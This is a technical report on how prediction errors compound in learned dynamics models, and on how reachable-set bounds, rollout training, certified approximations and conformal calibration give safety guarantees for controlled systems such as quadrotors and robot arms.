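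Suppose a model $f$ is wrong by at most $\delta$ in a single step, and one step of $f$ multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $L$ when both receive the same action. The smallest such $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and real states after $k$ steps, with $e_0 = 0$.

The error at the next step has two sources. The model starts from a slightly wrong state, and it then makes a new mistake. Leaving out the actions, which are the same throughout,

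$$e_{k+1} \;\le\; \| f(\hat{x}_k) - f(x_k) \| + \| f(x_k) - f_{\text{real}}(x_k) \| \;\le\; L\, e_k + \delta$$

The error is therefore at most $\delta$ after one step, $\delta + L\delta$ after two, and so on. After $H$ steps the terms add up to

$$e_H \;\le\; \delta\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) \;=\; \delta\, \frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

or $H\delta$ if $L = 1$. The table gives this bound for a one-step error of 0.01.

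| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.09 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.64 |

The Lipschitz constant hardly matters over 10 steps, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the bound more than a hundred times larger over 50 steps.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of the bound that also covers random systems, and shows that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models. It recommends controlling the Lipschitz constant of a learned model as a form of regularisation.

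The theorem uses the smaller of the model's and the real system's Lipschitz constants, because the same argument works with the two swapped. A penalty that lowers the model's constant therefore seems to help little. If the real system's constant is 1.1, lowering the model's from 1.3 to 1.1 doesn't improve the bound.

But the version with the real system's constant requires $\delta$ to hold at the states the model predicts, which may be far from any recording. The version with the model's constant requires $\delta$ to hold only at states the real system visits, where data can test the model's accuracy. Limiting the model's amplification is therefore most useful when rollouts stray from the recorded states.

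### The argument for the penalty

The argument that a reachability penalty improves long-range predictions has three steps:

1. A smaller enclosure means that the model's exact reachable set is smaller.
2. A smaller reachable set means that the model amplifies errors less.
3. A model that amplifies errors less accumulates less error.

The first step can fail because an enclosure can also shrink by fitting the model's reachable set more closely. The model's predictions may then be easier to bound but no more accurate.

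The second step is mostly sound, and it gives a reason to penalise tubes instead of Lipschitz constants. Consider the linear model

$$x_1' = 0.5x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_2' = 0.5x_2$$

In Euclidean distance, the model's Lipschitz constant is about 1.21, so the bound after 50 steps is about 59,000 times $\delta$. The model can amplify a difference for a step or two, but the difference then decays. Summing the actual amplification over 50 steps gives a bound of about $5.3\delta$. A reachable tube that tracks dependencies between coordinates, as a zonotope does, reflects this decay. A penalty on the one-step Lipschitz constant would push training away from this harmless model.

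A tube misses some amplification because it follows only the uncertainty present at the start. Suppose a model shrinks differences tenfold in its first step and magnifies them tenfold in its second. After two steps the tube is back to its original width, but an error made in the first step has grown tenfold. Starting the training episodes at many points in the recordings largely fixes this, since some tubes then begin just before the expansion.

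The third step holds only if $\delta$ stays the same, and sometimes it can't.

### When the real system expands

Take two states a distance $d$ apart, and suppose the real system moves them to a distance $L_{\text{real}}\, d$ under the same action. If the model's constant $L$ is smaller, its two predictions are too close together, so at least one of them must be wrong. The triangle inequality gives

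$$\delta \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_{\text{real}} - L)\, d$$

A model that contracts more than the real system therefore has an unavoidable one-step error, and it grows with the distance between the states.

Suppose the real system is $x' = 1.05x$, and an engineer fits $x' = ax$ to noise-free data with a variance of 1. The loss is the one-step squared error plus a reachability penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$, a radius of 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps:

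$$(a - 1.05)^2 + 0.01\, \log\!\left(1 + \sum_{t=1}^{10} 0.2\,a^t\right)$$

The loss is lowest at $a = 1.030$, which gives a smaller tube. The one-step squared error rises only from 0 to 0.0004, so a one-step test would barely reveal the change. But after 50 steps the real state has grown by a factor of 11.5, while the model predicts a factor of about 4.5.

The size of this bias depends heavily on the prediction loss. If the engineer instead averages the squared error of a rollout over the same ten steps, the best coefficient is 1.0497, and the predicted growth after 50 steps is 11.3. A small error in $a$ increases the rollout loss much more because the error compounds with each step. $\lambda$ would have to be about 60 times larger to produce the same bias as before. Shen and Chou train on rollouts and give later steps more weight, so their models have some protection against this bias.

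Chaotic systems are the hardest case. Their nearby trajectories separate, so a model with $L$ below 1 everywhere can't be chaotic. In the Lorenz 63 weather model, small errors grow on average by a factor of about 1,000 every eight units of time. A perfect learned model of this system would have a rapidly widening tube, so the penalty would favour a less accurate model with a narrower one. If the penalty is strong enough, the learned model's rollouts may settle at a point or repeat a cycle, neither of which resembles the real motion. The dissipative models of Tang and colleagues avoid this conflict because they limit where trajectories can go without limiting how fast they separate.

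### When the system is stable and the data are noisy

For a stable system, the same pull towards contraction can improve predictions. Suppose the real system is $x' = 0.9x$ plus random disturbances. A coefficient fitted to about 30 recorded steps is typically off by about 0.08, so one recording might give 0.98 and another 0.82.

These errors are equal in size but have very different effects. From a starting state of 1, the average real state after 50 steps is 0.005. The model with coefficient 0.98 predicts 0.36, while the one with 0.82 predicts almost exactly 0. The table shows how the penalty from the previous example changes each fit.

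| | Fit too high | Fit too low |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient without penalty | 0.980 | 0.820 |
| Coefficient with penalty | 0.963 | 0.810 |
| Error after 7 steps, without penalty | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Error after 7 steps, with penalty | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Error after 50 steps, without penalty | 0.36 | 0.005 |
| Error after 50 steps, with penalty | 0.15 | 0.005 |

The penalty lowers both fitted coefficients, but it lowers the overestimated one more because wider tubes give a larger gradient. It removes more than half of that fit's large error at step 50 and adds only slightly to the other fit's error at step 7. Here it works like other regularisers that trade a little bias for less sensitivity to noise.

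Whether the system expands or contracts also mattered most in an older study of unpenalised models. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained one-step neural networks on linear systems with three state coordinates. They set the eigenvalues, which determine whether the state eventually grows or decays, and drew the other coefficients at random.

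For stable systems, the prediction error soon levelled off instead of growing with every step. The error rose quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and beyond 1 it grew too fast to plot. More noise raised the error but didn't make it compound faster. Going from 3 state coordinates to 81 didn't make it compound faster either, as long as the researchers kept the strength of the dynamics the same. On simulated robots, no type of model was consistently best.

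Lambert and colleagues included a baseline that always predicted a state of zero. It was about as accurate as the neural networks on the linear systems, although they note that it would be useless for control. Its reachable set has zero width, so it would also minimise a reachability penalty. Low error and small reachable sets on a stable system therefore don't show that a model has learned how the state responds to anything.

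### Telling less looseness from too much contraction

A penalty can shrink an enclosure by reducing its looseness, which is harmless, by correcting a model that expands too much, or by making the model contract more than the real system, which is harmful. To tell which has happened, an engineer needs to measure the width of the enclosure, the spread of rollouts from the learned model, and the spread of trajectories of the real system or a trusted simulator, all from the same starting states and actions.

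The table gives made-up widths for an unpenalised model and for two ways in which training could halve its enclosure.

| | Enclosure | Spread of model | Spread of real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With penalty, less looseness | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With penalty, too much contraction | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Comparing the enclosure only with the real spread gives 1.5 for both penalised models, but they differ in the middle column. In the last row, the enclosure is as loose as it was without the penalty, and the model's spread is half the correct value.

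The engineer should repeat the comparison at several steps, because a small contraction bias takes time to show. In the expanding example, the penalised model's spread is 98% of the real one after one step, 83% after ten and 39% after 50. Prediction errors beyond the training horizon provide another check. Measuring the spread on real hardware requires several runs from nearby starting states under the same actions, and ordinary recordings rarely contain such runs.

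A model that learns its own state coordinates can also shrink the widths without changing its predictions. If it divides all its internal coordinates by 100 and its decoder multiplies them back, every width falls a hundredfold. *SJEPA* (Huang, 2026) studied a related pressure towards simple equations of motion in learned coordinates. In pendulum experiments, learning the coordinates and equations together gave simpler equations and lower rollout error than fitting the equations afterwards. Without constraints on the coordinates, however, the model could make its equations trivial by mapping every observation to nearly the same point. DiffReach's models avoid this kind of collapse because they predict measured quantities such as positions, which give them a fixed target.

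### DiffReach's certified-training experiment

The most direct test of a reachability penalty on dynamics models comes from Shen and Chou, who compare networks trained with and without it on the two tasks described earlier, pushing a T-shaped block and flying a quadrotor.

For block-pushing, the researchers trained a discrete-time model, a neural ODE and a controller on data from a physics simulator. The action is the velocity of the cylinder that pushes the block. For the quadrotor, they trained a discrete-time model of position and a neural controller that turns a desired velocity into thrust and torques. The quadrotor data came from the known equations of motion under a standard feedback controller.

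The networks were tested on 1,000 random initial sets with matching test trajectories. The tests measured each network's prediction error, or tracking error for controllers, and the volume of the enclosures. For comparison, a box was placed around 64 simulated trajectories of the true system at every step.

The penalised networks were slightly less accurate than those from standard training. Their enclosures were much smaller and much closer in volume to the sampled boxes. States that Shen and Chou drew from the enclosures also overlapped closely with the simulated trajectories.

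The penalty therefore made the networks easier to bound but slightly less accurate. If excessive amplification had been the main source of error, the penalty should have made them more accurate. The accuracy results may also favour the penalty, because the quadrotor's position model is an easy case. Moving a quadrotor's starting point by 10 centimetres should move its whole path by about 10 centimetres, so the real system neither expands nor contracts much in the model's coordinates.

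Shen and Chou show these results only as plots and give no numbers for the loss of accuracy or the gain in tightness. When they extended the quadrotor's horizon to five times its original length, they reported volume ratios but no prediction errors. Their results therefore do not show whether the slight loss of accuracy grows at longer horizons, as it does in the expanding scalar example.

The sampled boxes are also somewhat too small, though less so for the discrete-time models than in the earlier twelve-dimensional example. If the states fill a box evenly, the box around 64 samples covers on average 91% of the true volume for the quadrotor model, which has three coordinates, and 86% for the block-pushing model, which has five. The shortfall can be larger if the dynamics stretch the set into thin corners.

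More seriously, without the learned model's own spread, the experiment can't show how much of the reduction in volume came from tighter bounds and how much from contraction. A similar volume also doesn't show that the enclosure contains the real states, since two boxes of equal volume may not overlap.

### Training on rollouts without a penalty

A reachability penalty discourages amplification regardless of the data, whereas a rollout loss discourages it only where it makes the predictions wrong. To justify its computing time as a way of improving accuracy, the penalty would have to produce more accurate predictions than a rollout loss alone.

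In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) measured the effect of changing only the training loss while keeping the network and its starting weights the same. Their model is a neural network with random weights in its last layer, so it predicts a distribution instead of a single state.

On 18 simulated systems, 13 of them chaotic, every multi-step loss that trained stably ranked better overall than the standard single-step loss. But "multi-step" is broader here than in the loss formula at the start of this report, because it includes losses computed over a stretch of a trajectory while the model receives the true state at every step. One of these losses was among the strongest on the simulated systems, so the benchmark doesn't show that rollouts caused the improvement.

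Rollout training also suffered from the amplification problem, because backpropagation through a rollout multiplies the gradient by the model's sensitivity at each step, and on a chaotic system this product can become very large. When Brunzema and colleagues used the usual likelihood loss, the gradients became infinite or undefined on every chaotic system. Training stayed stable when they switched to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalises large errors roughly in proportion to their size instead of their square. A penalty on raw tube widths would have the same problem, but the logarithm in DiffReach's penalty reduces it.

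Rollouts made a clear difference on recordings from a real self-balancing unicycle robot. The table gives the median errors.

| Training loss | One-step squared error | Error at step 100 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, single steps | 0.005 | 0.371 | 1.4 |
| CRPS, true state given at each step | 0.005 | 0.200 | 2.0 |
| Likelihood, rollouts | 0.010 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
| CRPS, rollouts | 0.010 | 0.021 | 3.9 |

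Rollout training with the CRPS doubled the one-step error compared with the standard loss, but reduced the error at step 100 by a factor of about 18. After training on 40-step rollouts, the model made stable predictions for up to 700 steps. Singh's walking robot showed the same pattern.

These gains are far larger than any yet reported for a reachability penalty, and rollout training needs no bounds. They may also help explain why the penalty didn't improve accuracy in DiffReach. If DiffReach's standard training used the same rollout loss, as the paper's description suggests, that loss may already have removed most of the harmful amplification.

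However, the results may not carry over directly. DiffReach's networks predict a single state, and Brunzema and colleagues note that training such networks on short rollouts can help, but longer rollouts have sometimes made the model less useful for its intended task.

### Predicting the endpoint directly

Another way to avoid compounding errors is to predict the final state without a rollout. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, train a network to do this in one pass from the starting state and the full list of actions. One part of the network compresses the actions into a fixed-length vector, and another combines that vector with the starting state. The same network handles any number of steps up to a chosen maximum, usually 100 in their experiments.

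If its error at horizon $H$ is at most $\delta_H$, nothing multiplies that error further. Its guarantee is better than a rollout's whenever

$$\delta_H \;<\; \delta\, \frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

Here $L$ is the real system's Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues stress that this only moves the difficulty, because the effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. In a chaotic system, for example, the final state depends so sensitively on the starting state that $\delta_H$ could also become large.

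The tests used four simulated bodies that run, walk or hop. On recordings of a humanoid under a trained controller, the direct model's squared error after 100 steps was 5.8, compared with 17.5 for a physics-based neural ODE and 49.5 for a recurrent model trained on at most three steps. Under random actions, however, the neural ODE was more accurate than the direct model for a running cheetah after 200 steps, and far more accurate for a hopping robot after one step.

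Li and colleagues retrained the recurrent model on up to 100 steps to find out whether the architecture or the training horizon mattered more. The table gives squared errors for the humanoid on rescaled states.

| Steps ahead | Direct, trained on up to 100 steps | Recurrent, trained on up to 100 steps | Recurrent, trained on up to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.345 | 0.139 |
| 16 | 0.239 | 0.258 | 0.432 |
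| 100 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 0.776 |
| 200 | 0.323 | 0.348 | 0.888 |

Training over a longer horizon closed about 93% of the gap between the two models at 100 steps, so the horizon explains most of the difference. It also made the recurrent model's one-step error about 2.5 times larger. A similar trade-off appeared on the balancing robot.

Direct prediction would also change how a verifier computes reachable sets. With fixed actions, it could bound the state at step 100 in a single pass through one network, without re-enclosing the set at each intermediate step. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces the separate predictions for each horizon to form a consistent trajectory. The sets for steps 30 and 31 could each be tight and still describe positions that no single motion connects.

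## From bounds on the model to bounds on the real system

A sound reachable tube bounds the trajectories of the learned model, but it guarantees nothing about the real system unless the model error is also bounded.

Suppose the real system is $x' = 1.1x$, the learned model is $x' = 0.9x$, and the state starts within 0.1 of zero. Any state 0.15 or more from zero is unsafe. The model's reachable set shrinks from a radius of 0.1 to 0.059 over five steps, so a verifier correctly proves that the model stays safe, but the real system can reach the unsafe state 0.161 in the same five steps.

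### Adding the error to the enclosure

The repair is to treat the model error as a disturbance. Suppose the model's next state differs from the real one by at most $\delta$ in each coordinate, for every state in a region $X$ and every action the system may take. The real system then follows

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le \delta$$

for as long as it stays in $X$. The verifier bounds the model's next state as before and widens the result by $\delta$ on every side:

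$$E_{t+1} \supseteq f(E_t, u_t) \oplus [-\delta, \delta]^n, \qquad \text{provided } E_t \subseteq X$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. For a zonotope, this takes one extra generator per coordinate. If $E_t$ contains the real state at time $t$, then $E_{t+1}$ contains it at time $t+1$. Once an enclosure extends outside $X$, the calculation has to stop, because the error there could be any size. In continuous time, $\delta$ bounds the error in the rate of change, and the tube must also stay inside $X$ between the time points.

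In the example the error is $0.2|x|$, so $\delta = 0.06$ is valid for $|x|$ up to 0.3. The sound radius follows $r' = 0.9r + 0.06$. The last column of the table gives the sound radius for a more accurate model, $x' = 1.08x$, whose error on the same region is at most 0.006.

| Step | Model's own radius (0.9) | True radius | Sound radius (0.9) | Sound radius (1.08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
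| 1 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.114 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.121 | 0.195 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.133 | 0.236 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 0.146 | 0.272 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.161 | 0.305 | 0.182 |

The enclosure at step 5 is still valid, because the verifier computed it from the step 4 enclosure, which lies inside the region. But the step 5 enclosure extends past 0.3, so there is no valid bound for step 6. With the more accurate model, the bounds remain valid until step 10.

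A reachability penalty alone would prefer the worse model. At step 5 the model with coefficient 0.9 has a radius of 0.059, and the one with 1.08 has a radius of 0.147. Counting the error reverses the order. For any coefficient $a$ up to 1.1 and a valid region of radius $\rho$, the sound radius follows

$$r' = ar + (1.1 - a)\rho = 1.1r + (1.1 - a)(\rho - r)$$

The last term accounts for the model contracting more than the real system does. As long as the tube is inside the region, lowering $a$ makes the sound tube wider, because the added model error outweighs the reduction in the model's own tube.

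Part of the excess comes from using one $\delta$ for the whole region, even though the error is smaller near zero. With separate error bounds of 0.02 for $|x|$ up to 0.1, 0.04 up to 0.2 and 0.06 up to 0.3, the sound radius at step 5 falls from 0.305 to 0.210.

The hard part is finding $\delta$. The largest error on a test set isn't enough, because the error may be larger between the test points.

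### Proving the bound from known equations

If the engineer knows the system's equations, the model error is the difference between two known functions, and a verifier can bound it. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues do this for ReLU networks. They train a network to minimise its average error plus a small multiple of the largest error in each batch, then try to prove that its error is at most $\delta$ everywhere in a chosen region.

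A ReLU network is piecewise linear, but the equations may contain sines, square roots and products. Earlier work gave the whole problem to an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas involving arithmetic. This is exhaustive but very slow for all but small networks. Mathiesen and colleagues make the equations linear first:

1. Cut the region into boxes.
2. In each box, replace the equations with a first-order Taylor model around the centre.
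3. Use a neural network verifier to search the box for a state where the network could differ from this approximation by $\delta$ or more, allowing for the worst remainder.
4. If there is no such state, certify the box. If the verifier finds one, compute the true error there. An error above $\delta$ is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the approximation was too loose, so halve the box and try again.

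Halving a box shrinks the remainder quickly. For $f(x) = x^2$ on a box of radius $r$, the remainder lies between 0 and $r^2$, so halving the radius cuts this range to a quarter. The algorithm handles each output separately and splits first along the coordinates that contribute most to the remainder, which saves many splits when only some of the equations are nonlinear. In the worst case, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

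The main benchmark has ten systems with up to seven state coordinates, each with a network of three 64-unit layers. The method certified the whole region for all ten, in at most 95 seconds each. The SMT solver from earlier work finished only two of them within an hour. On one of those two, a water tank, the solver took 459 seconds and the new method took 0.56 seconds.

These proofs cover a single evaluation of the model at every state in the region. The inflation rule extends them to whole trajectories, but the errors then accumulate as in the table above. In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues avoided this by using a Koopman network, which maps the initial state to coordinates in which the dynamics are close to linear and predicts the next 50 states directly. With an allowed error of 0.1, they certified 99.03% of the region of initial states and found 29 counterexamples. For an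 initial set inside the certified part, a verifier could widen each of the 50 predicted sets by 0.1 just once. The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. This is below the allowed 0.1, so the average error did not reveal the counterexamples.

If a proof of this kind covers actions as well as states, its bound holds for any policy that keeps both within the verified region. The benchmark systems take only the state as input, but the method allows extra inputs, so an engineer could add a range of actions to the region. This would require more boxes. The proof does not depend on the amount of training data, although more data may produce a network that satisfies a smaller $\delta$.

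The main objection is that the equations are also a model. A quadrotor's equations usually leave out gusts and worn propellers, so they don't fully describe the real machine. The method can include a bounded disturbance in its linear bounds, but someone has to supply the bound on that disturbance. In one of the paper's experiments, the reference was itself a learned model, a network with 4.2 million parameters trained on trajectories of the Lorenz system. The verifier compared it with a compressed network of 67,000 parameters, and checking an error bound of 0.6 took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. Such a check can show that the two networks agree, but not that either describes the Lorenz system accurately.

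### Fitting uncertainty sets to recordings

If the real system's equations aren't available, an engineer can choose the disturbance set from recordings of the system. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every step, its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce, for all the initial states and inputs under which the system may operate. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024), this property is necessary and sufficient for transferring a safety proof from the model to the system. But a finite number of recordings can't establish it, so the paper's method requires only that the model's reachable sets contain all the recorded outputs.

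The basic version leaves the model's dynamics unchanged and fits zonotopes to the uncertainty in its initial state and inputs. It linearises the model around each planned trajectory. A linear program then scales the generators to give the smallest sets that contain all the measurements, as in the zonotope method for single predictions described earlier.

In the scalar example, let the model be $x' = 0.9x + d$ with $|d| \le s$, and suppose the recordings start at 0.1 and −0.1 and last five steps. At step 5 the real state is 0.161 from zero, while the model without disturbances predicts 0.059. Disturbances can shift the prediction by up to

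$$(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4)\, s = 4.095s$$

so $s$ must be at least $0.102 / 4.095 = 0.0249$. The earlier steps need less. This is under half of the worst-case bound of 0.06, and the fitted tube has exactly the right radius at step 5. At step 6, however, its radius is 0.170 and the true one is 0.177. A recording that started at 0.2 would also have needed an $s$ twice as large. The fit is reliable only for the horizon and the conditions of the recordings.

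The same kind of failure occurred in Lützow and Althoff's simulations. They fitted purely additive disturbances to six-step recordings of the Lorenz system, and on ten-step validation data some measurements lay outside the reachable set at the last step. The uncertainty in that system is in the coefficients, so an additive disturbance describes it badly. Averaged over four test systems, additive disturbance sets produced reachable sets 1.88 times as large as those of the true model, while uncertainty sets that entered the equations where the true uncertainty does produced reachable sets of the true size.

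If the engineer fitted the model using over-approximate reachable sets, they have to verify it later with the same algorithm or a looser one. A tighter algorithm might compute sets that leave out some of the recorded outputs, and the safety proof would then no longer carry over to the real system.

#### Choosing the dynamics as well

Lützow and Althoff also learn the dynamics from data, using genetic programming, which evolves a population of formulas by selection and mutation. Some formulas with small prediction errors had exploding reachable sets. They therefore select formulas by squared error at first. In the last few generations, they fit the uncertainty to the recordings and select by the size of the resulting reachable sets.

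On two nonlinear systems, this reduced the average size of the model's sets from 12.7 to 6.5 times that of the true model's sets. The share of runs that failed, either because no conformant model was found or because its sets were over 100 times too large, fell from 29.6% to 0.1%. The averages leave out the failed runs, so they understate the improvement.

This selection rule closely resembles the reachability penalty, but it measures the sets after adding the model error. A formula that contracts too much gains no advantage, because larger disturbances are then needed to cover the recordings. The rule requires solving a linear program for every candidate, so the method uses it only at the end and on small data sets.

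#### How many recordings are enough

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, calculate how well fitted sets cover new recordings. Their framework, ConfID, fits $k$ generator lengths to $n$ recordings. If these and a future recording are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected probability of covering the future one is at least

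$$1 - \frac{k}{n+1}$$

This is because at most $k$ recordings determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. A new recording can fall outside the sets only if it would be one of the recordings that determine the solution for all $n+1$. By symmetry, this has probability at most $k/(n+1)$. In the scalar example $k = 1$, because only the recording that requires the largest disturbance determines the solution.

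A second bound limits the risk of an unlucky set of recordings. For a pendulum with five unknown lengths, 500 recordings guarantee at least 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings. These guarantees apply to whole trajectories, because a recording counts as covered only if every step in it is covered.

ConfID can also impose stricter requirements, such as trace conformance, where the model must reproduce a whole sequence of outputs with one consistent choice of disturbances. In the scalar example, this raises $s$ from 0.0249 to 0.0293, because the real system's departure from the model grows to that size by the fifth step. Reachset conformance is enough to show that a system never enters an unsafe region, but proving properties that link different times, such as reaching a charger after leaving a room, requires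 trace conformance. On a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, models fitted only for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen trajectories.

The test on real data used an industrial robot arm and five-step windows, each lasting half a second. With 200 recorded windows, trace-conformant models reproduced 98% of unseen windows on average, compared with a theoretical guarantee of 97%. But the unseen windows came from the same 34 recorded motions as those 200, so the test does not measure how well the models reproduce new motions.

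The guarantee no longer holds if the policy changes, because the probability refers to the distribution that produced the recordings. The engineer can still run the model with new actions, but Lützow and colleagues list changed operating conditions as a limitation. The method also needs a twice-differentiable model, so it can use tanh networks but not ReLU networks.

### Calibrating the error with conformal prediction

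Conformal prediction measures the error of whole rollouts directly. An engineer runs the real system $n$ times, compares each run with the model's rollout, and gives each run a score, such as its largest prediction error. With the scores in increasing order, the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

becomes the radius $q$. The score of a new run is then at most $q$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the $n+1$ runs are equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy it. The guarantee holds for a bad model too, though $q$ will be large.

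Whether the guarantee is per step or per trajectory depends on the score. If the engineer calibrates each step separately at 90%, each step misses up to a tenth of the runs, and the missed runs may differ between steps. A union bound addresses this by dividing the allowed failure rate among the steps. Over 50 steps, a 10% rate leaves 0.2% for each. With 1,000 calibration runs, the radius at each step is then the second-largest error seen. At 100 steps it is the largest, and beyond 100 there is no finite radius. Calibrating 12 coordinates separately over 50 steps would take at least 5,999 runs for finite radii.

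In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh avoid this by giving each run a single score, its largest weighted error over all steps and coordinates. One radius, rescaled by the weights, then covers the whole trajectory. They propagate the initial set through the learned model and widen the resulting sets by the calibrated error. Because this error is measured over the full rollout, they add it to each set once and do not carry it into the next step. They also train the model to minimise a high quantile of its error instead of the mean square, since the large errors determine the radius.

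#### Conformal Reachability

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use calibration to train and verify control policies. They roll the model out from a known starting state under a given policy, put the calibrated radius around each prediction, and check whether any of these sets touches the unsafe region. They repeat this for $N$ new starting states and record the share $p$ that pass. Their lower bound on the probability that the real system stays safe over the horizon is

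$$\left(p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}}\right)(1 - \alpha)(1 - \eta)$$

where $\eta$ allows for an unrepresentative sample of starting states. They use $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. More starting states could raise it to at most 85.5%. Going higher requires a smaller $\alpha$ or $\eta$, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a wider tube.

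On a cart-pole, the resulting policy had a high safety guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful one beyond 20 steps. On two quadrotor tasks, some comparison policies did about as well, but only because they had learned to stay almost in place. The union bound and a single weighted score per run gave nearly the same results in most tests. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the error radii being similar at every step, which made the best weights close to uniform.

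Their theorem requires 90% coverage from every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over starting states. The runs that leave their tubes could all begin at states that pass the check. A slightly weaker bound needs only average coverage. A run can be unsafe only if its starting state fails the check or the run leaves its tube, so the probability of safety is at least the first factor minus $\alpha$. If all the starting states pass, this gives 0.870 instead of 0.873, before multiplying by $1 - \eta$. If only half pass, it gives 0.37 instead of 0.42.

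#### What more calibration data buys

Extra runs don't change the guaranteed 90%, but they make the coverage of any one calibration more predictable. Under the distribution that Hashemi and colleagues cite, the actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 100 runs and 1 point with 900.

Recordings set aside for calibration can't be used to fit the model's uncertainty, which matters when data are scarce. Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID, which uses every recording for fitting, with two methods that hold some back for calibration. In 50 trials on the quadrotor with 200 recordings each, ConfID's reachset-conformant models covered at least 90% of unseen cases in every trial. The other two methods fell below 90% in up to 12 and up to 16 trials.

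### When the policy or the system changes

A conformal radius is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration runs. Suppose the real system is $x' = x + u$ and the model is $x' = x + 0.9u$, so the one-step error is $0.1|u|$. If the calibration policy uses actions of size at most 0.1, the errors are at most 0.01. A new policy with actions of size 1 produces errors of 0.1, all of which fall outside the old radius. Ma and colleagues keep retraining their model on data from the latest policy for a related reason. Each new policy needs new calibration runs, and on real hardware those runs must happen before the safety guarantee exists.

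Hashemi and colleagues make room for some change by widening the radius in advance. They have in mind a model calibrated in a simulator and used on a real machine. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the error distribution moves by at most $\tau$, a guarantee of $1 - \alpha$ requires the calibration quantile at level

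$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)(1 - \alpha + \tau)$$

With many runs, keeping a 95% guarantee under a shift of 0.03 requires using roughly the 98% quantile of the calibration errors. Under a shift of 0.05, keeping that guarantee is impossible, because the 5% of probability that moves could all go to errors larger than any in the calibration data.

Total variation is a conservative measure for this purpose. Suppose the calibration errors are uniform between 0 and 1, and the real errors are 10% larger, so they are uniform between 0 and 1.1. The total variation distance is 0.091, which rules out a robust 95% guarantee, although the failure rate of the original radius would rise only from 5% to about 14%. The user also has to choose $\tau$. Estimating it for a new policy would require runs under that policy, and the user could use those runs to recalibrate the radius directly.

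### Certainty or 95% over a long horizon

A deterministic bound has to assume that every error pushes in the same direction. For the earlier case with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a one-step error of 0.01, that gives a radius of 0.5 after 50 steps. If the errors are independent and uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, they mostly cancel, and a tube less than a fifth as wide, with a radius of 0.09, contains 95% of whole trajectories. If the errors have a systematic bias, such as over-contraction, they don't cancel and most of this reduction in width disappears.

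It matters just as much whether the 95% applies to each step or to the whole trajectory. If it applies to each step and failures are independent, only about 8% of trajectories stay inside the tube for all 50 steps. If it applies to the whole trajectory, a robot that makes 1,000 runs may still leave its tube in about 50 of them. A robot that leaves the tube may not collide with anything, but its position is no longer bounded. A deterministic bound holds on every run, as long as $\delta$ is correct and the tube stays in the valid region. In the over-contracting example, the tube stayed in that region for five steps.

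It is hard to get the same assurance by calibrating on more data. For a failure rate of one in a million, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration runs to give a finite radius.

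## Safety verification and planning with reachable sets

A safety question asks whether any state in the initial set can lead the system into an unsafe region within the horizon. A verifier that uses both enclosures and simulation can give three verdicts:

- **Safe:** no enclosure in the tube overlaps the unsafe region.
- **Unsafe:** a simulated trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe region.
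- **Undecided:** an enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, but the search finds no trajectory that enters it.

The two-ReLU model from the discrete-time section can produce all three. Its coordinates start between −1 and 1. After one step, the first coordinate is at most 1, but CROWN's upper bound is 1.5. Splitting the initial square into squares of side $s$ lowers the bound to $1 + s/4$.

| Unsafe if the first coordinate reaches | Verdict without splitting | Verdict after splitting |
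|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Safe | Not needed |
| 1.2 | Undecided | Safe with 16 pieces |
| 1.05 | Undecided | Safe with 256 pieces |
| 0.9 | Unsafe: the start (1, 0) leads to 1 | Not needed |

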